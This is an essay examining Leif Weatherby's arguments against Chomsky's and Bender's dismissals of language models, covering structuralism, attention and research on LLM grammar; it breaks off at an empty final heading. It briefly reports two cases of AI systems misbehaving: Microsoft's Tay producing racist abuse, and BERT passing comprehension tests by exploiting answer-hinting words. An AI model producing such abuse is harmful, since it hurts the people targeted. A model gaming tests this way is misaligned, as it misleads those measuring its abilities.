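# Leif Weatherby's disagreements with Noam Chomsky and the "stochastic parrots" critics of language models

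## What do the critics say, and what does Weatherby think they share?

Leif Weatherby teaches German at New York University and runs its Digital Theory Lab. Since 2023 he has argued that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce real language and real meaning, though not intelligence. He disagrees with two groups of critics. The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors dismissed ChatGPT in the New York Times in March 2023. The computational linguist Emily M. Bender and various colleagues had already argued that such programs only rearrange the outward forms of language. They called the programs "stochastic parrots", a name that is still in use. Weatherby thinks both groups misread what language is because of a habit they share.

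Weatherby first made his case in essays. *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine*, published in the magazine Jacobin in April 2023, opens with a Vanderbilt University office that used ChatGPT to draft its statement on a campus shooting, said so in a footnote, and apologised a day later. Weatherby called the debates at the time about machine intelligence "mostly vapor" and wanted people to view the systems as machines for producing culture. In *The Silicon-Tongued Devil* (Jacobin, January 2024), he asked the political left to scrutinize Chomsky's linguistics. He made the full argument in his book *Language Machines: Cultural AI and the End of Remainder Humanism* (2025), and gave a shorter version that year in an interview with Robin Manley for the Journal of the History of Ideas blog.

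The dispute is about large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. The model takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for each token that might follow. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next in an existing text. To write, the model selects one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions or solve problems.

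### Chomsky: statistics without explanation

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, contrast the human mind with this procedure. Ian Roberts is, like Chomsky, a professor of linguistics, and Jeffrey Watumull directs AI work at a technology company. The mind, they write, is not a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" that consumes hundreds of terabytes of data. A young child hears fairly little speech, yet quickly and unconsciously develops a grammar, a system of principles that determines which strings of words are sentences. Chomsky has long inferred from this that humans are born with a capacity, which he calls universal grammar, that determines which grammars they can acquire. The essay compares it to an operating system. An LLM lacks this capacity and needs far more text, so the three authors conclude that it differs from a child in kind.

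They think prediction falls short of thought even when it is correct. Suppose someone lets go of an apple. "The apple falls" describes the event, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" predicts it. An explanation adds a claim about unobserved cases (any such object would fall) and a cause (gravity). They say machine learning offers descriptions and predictions but no causes.

Linguists try to explain why speakers accept one sentence and reject another, or understand a sentence in only one way. For example, English speakers understand "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John is too stubborn for anyone to reason with. A program that worked by analogy might get this backwards. Since "John ate" means that John ate something or other, the program might treat the sentence as "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" with "Bill" left off, and interpret it to mean that John refuses to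 talk to someone or other. Chomsky and his colleagues write only that a program "may well" make this mistake, and they don't report testing the sentence on ChatGPT. The example therefore illustrates how they believe such systems work, but it isn't evidence that the systems do work that way.

Their argument about impossible languages is easier to test. If universal grammar exists, it rules some languages out. For example, no child could learn as a mother tongue a language whose rules depended on counting words instead of on phrases. According to the essay, ChatGPT and similar programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". If that is right, linguists can learn very little about English from the programs' success with it, because the programs would have done just as well with a language no human could speak. Researchers could test the premise by training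 a model on an invented language that humans can't learn, though the essay mentions no such experiment.

The essay ends with morality. Its three writers hold that true intelligence includes limiting one's own inventiveness by principles about what ought to be. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable for humans. ChatGPT listed considerations on either side, disclaimed any personal perspective and, when pressed, assigned responsibility to the people who design and use it. Chomsky and colleagues found in this "something like the banality of evil". The transcript is weak evidence for so large a charge, because the evasions may reflect a company's caution more than anything about prediction. The three writers themselves say that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could contribute on controversial subjects, a problem they trace back to Microsoft's chatbot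 Tay, which produced a stream of racist abuse in 2016.

### Bender: form without meaning

Bender's case starts from a definition. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, were writing before ChatGPT, about models such as BERT and GPT-2, and against colleagues who said that these models "understand" language. (NLU stands for natural language understanding, and Alexander Koller is a linguist at Saarland University.) Form, for them, is any observable realisation of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between a form and something outside language. The something outside is above all communicative intent, what a speaker wants to get across to someone by using an expression. Write E for the set of expressions and I for the set of communicative intents. Then meaning is the relation

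M ⊆ E × I

which contains every pair (e, i) such that speakers can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand e is to retrieve i from it.

A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meaning s, the part that stays constant across occasions. Listeners need both. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the standing meaning refers to a French emperor, but the listener has to work out from the situation that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat.

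It follows almost directly from these premises that a model trained on text alone cannot learn M or C. It receives only members of E, never pairs, and more text only adds more of E. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that "meaning" could be defined differently. They answered that a definition confined to language ignores the purpose of language, which is to convey intents. Weatherby, who follows the structuralist view that signs get their meaning from their relations to one another, rejects this answer.

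The paper's best-known passage is a thought experiment in which a very clever octopus stands in for the model. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. The octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict very accurately how B will answer A. It also observes which words appear in similar contexts and perhaps learns to swap them. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable, and starts answering A in B's place.

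O handles small talk well, because chat about the day only has to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions, and asks how it worked. O doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is and couldn't build the catapult. But B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O can't help, because nothing in B's old messages fits. (When the two researchers gave A's plea to GPT-2, it returned "You're not going to get away with this!") I think the catapult episode is more telling, though less memorable, because A accepts the reply as meaningful when all of its meaning comes from A.

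The bear example tests ingenuity as well as understanding of meaning, because it involves making a weapon. Bender and Koller added two narrower cases. A model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, has no way to learn how to execute a program. A model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs has no way to learn how many dogs in a given picture are jumping. Their claim covers only models that learn from form alone, and they allowed that text paired with pictures, or reading exercises that mark how one passage relates to another, might teach a model some aspects of meaning. This limit matters for present-day LLMs because developers usually train them beyond text prediction.

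*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) brought the argument to a much larger public. Bender wrote the paper with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Some of the publicity came from how Google treated Gebru and Mitchell, who worked there. According to Bender's slides for *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, the company told Gebru to retract the paper or remove its employees' names, and within three months it had fired both women.

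The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (Stochastic means random.) Readers still find the output coherent, for the same reason as A on the island. People interpret words by building a partial picture of whoever produced them, even when nobody meant anything.

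Most of the paper is about harm. Training uses energy, and one procedure emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for the average person. Training also costs money, which keeps out poorer researchers and smaller languages. Text from the internet overrepresents dominant groups. GPT-2's developers, for example, collected pages linked from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men. Nobody can document a collection that large after the fact. Models repeat and amplify the stereotypes and slurs in their training text, and can leak personal details from it. Extremists can use models to fill recruitment boards with fake sympathisers. Fluent mistranslation can get people arrested, as it did a Palestinian man whose "good morning" on Facebook was translated into Hebrew as "attack them". The race to beat benchmarks also draws researchers away from other work.

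Only some of this depends on the parrot thesis. The models would use as much energy even if they understood every word, and Bender and colleagues note that the leaks have nothing to do with whether the text seems coherent. The thesis matters where readers take generated text for the words of someone accountable for it.

The two camps agree on little beyond their verdict on language models. Chomsky locates language in an inborn capacity of the individual mind, while Bender locates it in communication between people who share attention and guess at one another's purposes. Chomsky thinks a child needs very little data to learn a language. Bender and Koller stress the child's need for interaction, citing evidence that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object with them but not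 from someone speaking behind a screen. Bender and Koller's paper also grants that models learn a fair amount of grammatical structure, such as agreement between subject and verb, while the Times essay charges them with "linguistic incompetence". A machine that learned from pictures and conversation might in principle satisfy Bender, but presumably not Chomsky.

### Remainder humanism

Weatherby thinks both positions rely on what he calls remainder humanism, which defines the human by whatever machines supposedly still cannot truly do. He described it to Manley as saying that "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly", and compared it to the race against a steam drill run by John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore. Under this definition, the human shrinks as machines take over more activities. The literary scholar Ted Underwood, in an endorsement on The Nile's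 page for *Language Machines*, speaks of a human essence defined as "the shrinking negative space left by technology".

Fluent language had long seemed uniquely human, so the habit of setting humans apart from machines reached a dead end with ChatGPT. Weatherby says that Bender then "retreats" to the speaker's intent as the essence of language, while Chomsky insists that language is cognition, not words. REINCANTAMENTO's *Drop #51. Poetics is All You Need*, a review of Weatherby's book, quotes him as saying that the critics all withdraw "a human core from the synthetic generator".

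Weatherby complains that nobody says what this core is. Book Summaries' *Language Machines*, an unsigned digest of the book, describes this as the lack of a "positive doctrine of the human". If the human is defined as whatever machines can't do, the definition has to change whenever they improve. Deontologistics' *Computation and its Connotations*, another review, quotes Weatherby on the resulting "moving yet allegedly bright line between human and machine". He thinks critics who defend that line stop looking at the language in front of them. In his view, fixating on the difference between humans and machines gets in the way of analysis, though he doesn't claim they are the same. He makes the same criticism of people who fear superintelligence, who in his view concede that machines are better at everything and then ask how to survive on a "tiny patch of remaining earth".

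The label fits Chomsky and Bender only in part. Chomsky's position has hardly changed. Weatherby himself told Manley that Chomsky has been equating language with cognition since 1957, and universal grammar, true or not, is a positive account of something human. Bender published her definition two years before ChatGPT and based it on older work by the philosopher Paul Grice and the psychologist Herbert Clark. It is hard to call either position a retreat. The charge applies better to how critics treat tests. Bender and colleagues wrote that a model can "cheat its way through tests" that were supposed to require understanding, and if critics decide that every test a model passes was the wrong test, they are changing the standard. Bender and her colleagues had grounds for suspicion at the time, since BERT's score on one test of argument comprehension had fallen to chance once researchers balanced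 out the words that hinted at the answers. So the diagnosis cannot by itself show that Chomsky and Bender are wrong about language. For that, Weatherby needs an account of how text can have meaning without a speaker behind it.

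## Why does Weatherby hold that language models produce meaning?

Weatherby argues that LLMs capture enough of the relations between words to produce meaning without a speaker. He takes his structuralism from its founder, the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure (1857–1913). To explain how the relations between words become sentences, he uses a theory of poetry by the linguist Roman Jakobson.

### Words as coins

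In *Course in General Linguistics*, published posthumously in 1916, Saussure rejects the view that a language is a list of names for things. He holds that a sign joins a concept to a sound-image, the mental imprint of a spoken sound. Nothing in nature ties the two together. French speakers call an ox *boeuf*, while German speakers call it *Ochs*. No individual can change the pairing, because each generation inherits it from the one before.

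Saussure explains what a word means by comparing it with a coin. People can exchange a five-franc piece for something of a different kind, such as bread, or compare it with other money, such as a one-franc piece. The metal doesn't fix the coin's value. In a passage reproduced in Shmoop's *Ferdinand de Saussure Quotes*, he points out that a five-franc coin contained silver worth only half its face value. In the same way, a speaker exchanges a word for an idea, but the limits of the idea depend on which other words the language has. French *mouton* and English *sheep* can stand for the same animal, yet they differ in value because English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat. The essay *Value, Difference, and Exchange* (2026) quotes Saussure's conclusion that a word's content depends in the end on "what exists outside it".

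Computational linguists have usually worked with the distributional hypothesis, which the British linguist J. R. Firth put as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". A researcher collects many passages that contain "sheep" and infers its meaning from neighbours such as "wool" and "field". By contrast, Saussure's idea, which Weatherby calls the differential hypothesis, is that the whole system of a language determines what each word means. "Mutton" therefore limits the meaning of "sheep" even in a text about farming that never mentions meat.

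It is hard to see how LLMs could show which of the two hypotheses is right. On his blog, Deontologistics, the philosopher Peter Wolfendale discusses Word2Vec, an earlier program that represents each word as a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing in isolation; only the differences between words matter. Two networks that start from different random numbers tend to arrive at similar differences. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Yet Word2Vec learns all this from which words appear near each other. Its success is good evidence that ordinary text contains a system of differences, but both hypotheses predict that success.

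Saussure is also an awkward ally for a theory of language without cognition, because he says both halves of a sign are psychological and united by a bond in the brain. Weatherby can answer that the whole system belongs to a community and no single mind controls it, but an LLM isn't a community either. *the third Yes*, an essay on Weatherby's book, objects that Saussure's *langue*, the shared system of a language, is a social fact that people adjust through use, while a model's knowledge is a "statistical artifact". The model may record the system without taking part in it.

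### The ladder of reference

Weatherby opposes what he calls the "ladder of reference", the view that words first of all stand for things and that everything else in language, from syntax to poetry, rests on that. According to REINCANTAMENTO, he holds the philosopher Rudolf Carnap largely responsible for the view's influence. Carnap moved from the Vienna Circle to the University of Chicago in the mid-1930s and brought with him the ideas of the logician Gottlob Frege.

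Weatherby told Manley that the system of language comes first and makes reference possible, rather than being built up from designations such as "a rock" or "my mother". He thinks LLMs show this. A model trained only on text has no contact with rocks, only tokens and their relations, yet it writes fluently about geology. In *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, the political scientist Farrell (2025) quotes Weatherby's conclusion that LLMs should make people abandon the "primacy of reference". Weatherby writes that language is "first generative and only second communicative and referential". Farrell adds that Weatherby isn't denying that reality exists.

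LLMs show that a system can write coherently without having perceived what it writes about. Bender and Koller had already allowed for this in their thought experiment, where an octopus can make small talk. But LLMs don't show that reference is secondary to language, because most of the text they learn from was written by people who were referring to things. Similarly, someone who had studied thousands of maps could draw a convincing map of an invented coast without doing any surveying. That wouldn't make surveying secondary to map-making, because surveyors made the maps that the person studied. REINCANTAMENTO also raises this objection, citing Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen.

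### Poetry and attention

Weatherby proposes that Jakobson's poetic function, rather than reference, organises language. In *Linguistics and Poetics* (1960), Jakobson distinguishes six functions of language, one for each element of communication. The referential function concerns what a message is about, and the emotive function concerns the speaker's attitude. The poetic function is "focus on the message for its own sake", and it operates well beyond poems. Jakobson gives the example of a girl who always spoke of "the horrible Harry" because she hated him. "Dreadful" or "disgusting" would have expressed her hatred equally well, but she felt that "horrible" fitted him better, without realising that she was using a poetic device.

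Jakobson's most famous example is "I like Ike", the slogan of Dwight Eisenhower's presidential campaign. It has three one-syllable words, all with the same vowel sound. "Like" rhymes with "Ike" and contains it, which Jakobson hears as an image of a feeling that envelops its object. "Ike" in turn contains "I", which he hears as an image of the beloved enveloping the person who loves him. Jakobson thinks these sound patterns made the slogan more effective, though they give no information about Eisenhower.

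A general principle underlies such examples. Speakers select a word from a set of similar ones (child, kid, youngster, tot) and combine it with a word from another set (sleeps, dozes, nods, naps). Similarity normally matters for the selection. *Updating Roman Jakobson's 'Poetic Function' with Vector Semantics* (Kurzynski, 2025) quotes a definition of the poetic function in which the "principle of equivalence" extends to the combination as well. Words then belong together in a line because, for instance, they rhyme or take equally long to say.

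Jakobson calls the poetic function "subsidiary" everywhere except in verbal art. In a passage from one reader's published highlights of *Language Machines*, Weatherby calls Jakobson's attempt to include poetics in linguistics "salutary but backward", because he thinks poetics ought to include linguistics. He argues that reference and the other functions emerge from the poetic one. His evidence is attention, the step in which an LLM weighs how much each token in the text it is processing bears on another.

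Attention works as follows. The model holds a list of numbers for each token in the text. As *Ground-Up VLA*, an introduction to the technique, explains, it multiplies these lists by three tables of numbers that it learned in training. Each token thereby gets a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine which tokens are relevant to which, and the value holds what a relevant token contributes. With Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the formula is

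Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. The model divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, to stop them from growing too large. Softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, which the model uses to average the values. A guide by Mazouchi shows that when a model generates text, it also masks later tokens, so each token draws only on itself and earlier ones.

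In a simplified, invented example, "The river burst its bank", the word "bank" draws only on "river" and "its", with scaled scores of 2 and 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 and 1, and divides both by their sum, 8.39. The resulting weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The model then adds a mixture that comes mostly from "river" to its numbers for "bank", so later steps can treat "bank" as the edge of a river rather than a business.

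Weatherby says that through attention "LLMs learn how the message relates to itself". This resembles Jakobson's definition, since attention works on relations among the parts of a text. But attention can register relevance of any kind. It can link two rhyming words, or link "she" to a name three sentences earlier, which helps settle whom the text refers to. Weatherby would need a further argument for calling such a general mechanism poetic.

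Weatherby's main image, the "poetic heat map", conflates several parts of the model. He gives this name to "the value matrix in the model", describes it as a compression of the whole vocabulary "as valued by the attention heads", and says that the next word comes from a pool of words that "show up hot". The value matrix, V in the attention formula, is not much like a heat map. The attention weights are more like one, but they cover only the text the model is processing. If "mutton" doesn't occur in that text, "sheep" cannot attend to it, yet Saussure's value depends on absent words like "mutton". A relation of each word to all others would have to be in the numbers that the model learned in training. The "hot" words belong to the last step, where the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

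So attention alone cannot realise both Saussure's theory and Jakobson's, though a looser match is possible. According to *the third Yes*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood suggests that the learned numbers could correspond to Saussure's system. The final probabilities would then resemble Jakobson's selection, and attention would supply the relations within a combination. Weatherby wants more than this analogy. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, takes the book's core claim to be that language and computation "partake of common processes".

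In a passage that Farrell quotes, Weatherby writes that an LLM can produce poetry, by which he means language in new forms, "but only a person can write a poem", because a poem joins poetry to an intention. This distinction is consistent with his theory, which denies only that meaning needs an intention. Still, it looks rather like the kind of line between human and machine that he criticises others for drawing.

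### Does it matter whether readers can tell?

Weatherby also told Manley that no one can reliably tell LLM output from human writing, by eye or with software. Teachers who believe they can are "basically wrong", he said, and his own university switched off its plagiarism software soon after ChatGPT came out. He takes this inability to tell the two apart as evidence that LLMs have "captured language along its most essential axis".

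The premise is too strong. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are effective and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, paid readers to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by humans or machines. The majority vote of five people who often used LLMs for writing was wrong about one article. They outperformed most of the automatic detectors in the study, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the machine texts or reworked them to sound human. The five noticed words that the models often use, as well as formality and a lack of originality. Readers who seldom used LLMs did little better than chance, so Weatherby may well be right about many teachers. The study also tested whole articles, and a two-line email gives a reader much less evidence.

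His conclusion doesn't need the premise. Many people can recognise English by a native speaker of Dutch, and nobody infers that it isn't English. If LLMs have a recognisable style, they may still be writing real language in that style. Perfect imitation wouldn't have settled the matter either. The octopus praised the catapult just as B would have done, and Bender and Koller still deny that it meant anything. They and Weatherby hold different theories of meaning, and a detection experiment can't decide between those theories.

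### Inference, things and other languages

Wolfendale accepts much of the structuralist case, but he thinks Weatherby has misread Frege and neglected inference. Frege distinguished a phrase's reference from its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, so someone can understand both phrases without knowing that they refer to the same planet. Weatherby equates meaning with Frege's reference, whereas Wolfendale thinks sense is the better candidate. If Wolfendale is right, a follower of Frege needn't put reference first.

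Wolfendale is an inferentialist, like the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. Saussure begins with single signs, but inferentialists begin with whole sentences and ask what follows from them. Understanding "Tuesday" includes being able to infer "It's Wednesday tomorrow" from "It's Tuesday today". Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" at red objects. Even if the parrot is perfectly reliable, it doesn't understand "red", because it doesn't grasp that red things are coloured or that they aren't green.

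This parrot is nearly the opposite of a stochastic parrot, because it has contact with red things but lacks the relations between words. The example therefore supports Weatherby's position against anyone who thinks contact with the world is enough for meaning. So does Wolfendale's example of a blind biologist, who can understand what a tiger is without being able to recognise one on sight, but not without knowing that tigers are animals.

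Not every relation between words is an inference, which is a difficulty for Weatherby. "That's strange" and "that's queer", used literally, support much the same conclusions in most contexts, but "queer" has associations that "strange" lacks. Wolfendale argues that LLMs learn implications and associations together without separating them, and he thinks this is why they have generally been better at style than at consistency. He expects this gap to shrink in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and are trained partly on problems with checkable answers. As a compromise, he calls what LLMs learn "proto-cognitive". If he is right about reasoning models, inferentialists have less and less reason to deny that LLMs mean anything, but Weatherby also has less reason to keep cognition out of his account of language.

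Mercedes Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, doesn't deny that LLMs make meaning, but she separates calculating meaning from communicating it. The early transformer models she discusses calculated meaning from linguistic form alone, whereas things in the world also play a role when people communicate, in fiction as well as in fact. The results can look the same and still relate differently to the world. A guest may write in a hotel review that the bedroom window sticks because they struggled with it, while a model may write the same sentence because reviews often contain such complaints. The words have the same value in Saussure's sense in both reviews, but only the guest's review is a reason to ask for another room. Weatherby could accept all of this, since he agrees that LLMs work quite differently from people, but it suggests that his theory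 leaves out something readers need to know.

Kirschenbaum points out that Weatherby seems to assume Indo-European languages when he writes about language as a whole, and that the book's examples come only from English and German. This gap matters for a structuralist because the contrasts that give words their value differ from one language to the next. Further work could probably fill it, since attention operates on tokens from any language. Kirschenbaum also notes that the book leaves out aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, which Jakobson discusses in the essay Weatherby relies on. Jakobson suggests there that many aphasic patients have lost the ability to use language to talk about language.

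An older objection to structuralism is that knowing the code isn't enough to understand even a simple sentence, because one must also guess what someone is trying to say. A commenter on Farrell's post, who had studied at Bologna when the semiotician Umberto Eco worked there, recalled that Eco's early work explained codes with a device that measures the water level behind a dam and sends a signal to open it. He said Eco's later books were about "interpretive bets" because such guesses turned out to be necessary. A blog comment is weak evidence for the history of a discipline, but the photographer's "do a Napoleon" illustrates the need to guess.

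Weatherby's best reply is that meaning lies in the language that the text and its readers share, not inside the machine. A vending machine understands nothing about money, but the coins it gives as change can still buy bread. Similarly, the words in an LLM's output have the values that English gives them, whatever the model can or can't infer, and readers can interpret them as they would any other text. A critic might say that an LLM is more like a counterfeiter, because it makes new sentences instead of just passing on old ones. But new sentences, unlike money, don't need an authority to issue them.

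Words, like coins, have value only while people accept them, and people accept words partly because they can use them to refer to things and to draw conclusions. With this reply, Weatherby can still claim that LLMs produce meaning, but he would need other evidence that reference is secondary.

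## Where does Weatherby think Chomsky misreads language?

Weatherby objects that Chomsky defines language so narrowly that he excludes the words people use. He also argues that Chomsky can't explain how grammar connects with meaning, that Chomsky's most famous example undermines the point he uses it to make, and that the 2023 essay doesn't explain the cultural effects of LLMs. Neither Chomsky nor his co-authors, Roberts and Watumull, appear to have answered Weatherby in print, so any reply on their behalf has to be drawn from their other writing and from linguists who share their approach.

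### Words and the language faculty

Chomsky distinguishes I-language, the grammar in a speaker's mind, from E-language, the sentences that people say and write. He thinks only I-language is a proper subject for science. Weatherby complained to Manley that Chomsky and his followers end up "essentially saying that words aren't language". According to *Book Summaries*, Weatherby thinks excluding E-language is one reason the humanities gave up concrete work on language.

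Weatherby acknowledges Chomsky's reason for the exclusion. According to REINCANTAMENTO, Chomsky holds that a "why" question about language can't be answered from any collection of texts, however large. The texts show which sentences people produce, but not why grammar builds phrases inside phrases or why speakers accept one new sentence and reject another.

In *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, a reply to the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, Chomsky says that "universal grammar" is the usual term for "the theory of the genetic component of the human language faculty". That theory isn't about texts, and Chomsky is no more neglecting them than a physiologist who studies digestion is neglecting cooking. This is a good defence of Chomsky's choice of subject, but it gives little support to the 2023 essay, because a theory that isn't about texts can't be used to decide whether ChatGPT's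 sentences are language in the everyday sense. Linguists may reserve the word "language" for a part of human biology, but then "LLMs don't have language" is true by definition, and Weatherby needn't disagree.

Weatherby also has a rival account of recursion. For Chomsky, recursion is the mind's ability to put phrases inside phrases without limit, as in "the man who knew the woman who sold the car". The mind does this before anyone speaks. According to REINCANTAMENTO, Weatherby finds a different recursion in the output of LLMs, where each new token affects the choice of the next. But the two processes share little except the name. A program that prints "very", reads it back and prints "very" again also reuses its own output, and it has no phrases. Only experiments can show whether LLMs represent phrases inside phrases.

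### Kant or Descartes?

Immanuel Kant argued that people don't get the concept of cause from experience, because the mind must already apply it to have any ordered experience. As Manley explains, Weatherby considers Chomsky's project Kantian in this sense because Chomsky looks for what a mind must contain before it can acquire a language. Weatherby compares the statistical approach to that of David Hume, who traced the idea of cause to a habit we form from seeing certain events together.

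*Book Summaries* reports that Weatherby sees a "linking problem" in Chomsky, which is how an abstract grammatical structure maps onto specific meanings in an actual language. Weatherby sees the same gap in Kant, who had to connect the abstract concept of cause to particular sights, such as a stone breaking a window. Kant's solution was what he called the schematism, but Weatherby thinks neither Kant nor Chomsky finds a satisfactory way to connect the two levels.

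An example in the 2023 essay partly answers this objection. In "John is too stubborn to talk to", English grammar determines that John is the person others would talk to, not the one talking. A theory that explains this connects structure with meaning, but it doesn't explain what "stubborn" means or how it differs from "obstinate". The objection therefore holds for the meanings of words but not for the way sentences combine them. Saussure's theory has the opposite gap, because the contrast between "stubborn" and "obstinate" doesn't determine who is talking to whom. Weatherby also has a problem linking language to what it refers to. He told Manley that the system of language "precipitates" reference, but this metaphor doesn't explain how that happens.

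In Deontologistics, Wolfendale calls it "dubious" for Weatherby to reclassify Chomsky as a Kantian rather than a Cartesian, and adds that Weatherby misreads the schematism. He lists both as minor quibbles and doesn't argue for them. Chomsky did write a book called *Cartesian Linguistics*, though, and a contributor to *The Forever War*, on the blog Language Log, says that Chomsky's "fundamental allegiance is to rationalism". On this reading, Chomsky thinks that the parts of language he cares about follow from the logic of the situation, so nobody has to learn them. Duffley (2022), in *Caught Between an Empirical Rock and an Innate Hard Place*, instead traces Chomsky's innatism to Kant, as Weatherby does, and blames it for separating mind from matter. The disagreement matters little here, because anyone who believes in an inborn grammar has to explain how it connects with the words of English.

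### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Weatherby told Manley that the 2023 essay uses examples from Chomsky's first book, *Syntactic Structures* (1957), "without adjustment". That appears to be a mistake. The essay's main example, "John is too stubborn to talk to", seems to come from Chomsky's work of the 1980s, and the best-known sentence from the 1957 book isn't in the essay. Weatherby is right that the target is old, because Chomsky was already attacking statistical models of grammar in 1957. He did it with two strings of words:

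Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

As Konvička explains in *Colorless green ideas and the others*, Chomsky offered the first as meaningless but well formed, and the second as neither meaningful nor well formed. He concluded that grammar is independent of meaning. He also argued that a statistical model would have to rule out both strings "on identical grounds", since presumably neither had ever occurred in English.

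According to *Book Summaries*, Weatherby calls Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a performative contradiction. Chomsky wanted to show syntax without meaning, but to do it he had to choose words, and he chose them without regard to what they normally refer to. The result does mean something, because it stands for the idea of a grammatical but meaningless sentence. Weatherby takes this as a case of Jakobson's poetic function and concludes that syntax and meaning develop together. In an exchange that Jahn (2002) reproduces in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously*, Chomsky remarks that the sentence has been the source of "poems and arguments and music".

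A Chomskyan can reply that being a useful example doesn't give a sentence an ordinary meaning. This reply is strong because the second string is also a textbook example, one that stands for the idea of an ungrammatical sentence. If standing for an idea in linguistics were enough to make a string meaningful, both strings would be meaningful, but English speakers would still accept only the first, so Chomsky's contrast between them would remain.

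A better argument against calling "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" meaningless is that readers find "colorless green" absurd only because they know what both words mean. They also know that the ideas are sleeping, and that they are doing so furiously. So the sentence has a meaning, though an impossible one. This supports Weatherby's objection to the word "meaningless", but it also supports Chomsky, because readers work out what is sleeping from the grammar alone, without relying on similar sentences they have heard.

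### What LLMs learn about grammar

LLMs test Chomsky's conclusion about statistics. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, agree with him that being probable is different from being grammatical. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, roughly 64 times that of the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" (about 2⁻⁵⁵), because the grammatical sentence contains rarer words.

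Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in a single word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A program that counted sequences of up to four words couldn't do this, because "keys" is too far from the verb. GPT-2 preferred the correct verb in all but a few sentences of this type, while people produce the correct form about 85% of the time. So a statistical model can distinguish two unfamiliar strings by their grammar, which Chomsky thought impossible in 1957.

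These results also count against Weatherby's claim, as reported in *Book Summaries*, that LLMs capture the poetic and ideological features of language before they capture grammar. His evidence is a story that GPT-2 wrote in 2019 about a herd of unicorns. It matched the style of science journalism but gave the unicorns four horns, which is an error of consistency, not grammar. Language models seem to have picked up grammar early. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2011 model whose makers called its text "mostly grammatical" even though it wrote about "consistent street forests", and by 2016 researchers had found the beginnings of subject–verb agreement in such models.

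The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 25 commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article in July 2026. In one, Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics". They say the models are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words, whereas human language rests on a mental system that generates hierarchical thoughts. Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all of this is true. A model that learns from strings needn't represent only strings, just as children who learn from sounds don't represent only sounds. Probabilities don't exclude hierarchy either, since linguists have long worked with grammars that have both.

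They point to how models learn to form questions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner that moved the first one would get "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks (an older design than today's LLMs) learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training sentences with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on phrases. So the earlier failure came from the training objective, not from statistical learning itself.

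Futrell and Mahowald don't think LLMs replace linguistics. They say that linguistic theory still gives the best account of what speakers know, and that the models sometimes parse sentences wrongly. Several critics want them to concede more. In the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026), Jeff Lidz and Katherine Howitt say that the models explain neither the character of human languages nor how children acquire them, while Philip Resnik accepts LLMs as tools but not as models of cognition. Those criticisms are compatible with the evidence on agreement. The claim that the models are "useless for linguistics" is harder to defend, because researchers have already used them to test what linguists said could not be learned from text.

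### Impossible languages

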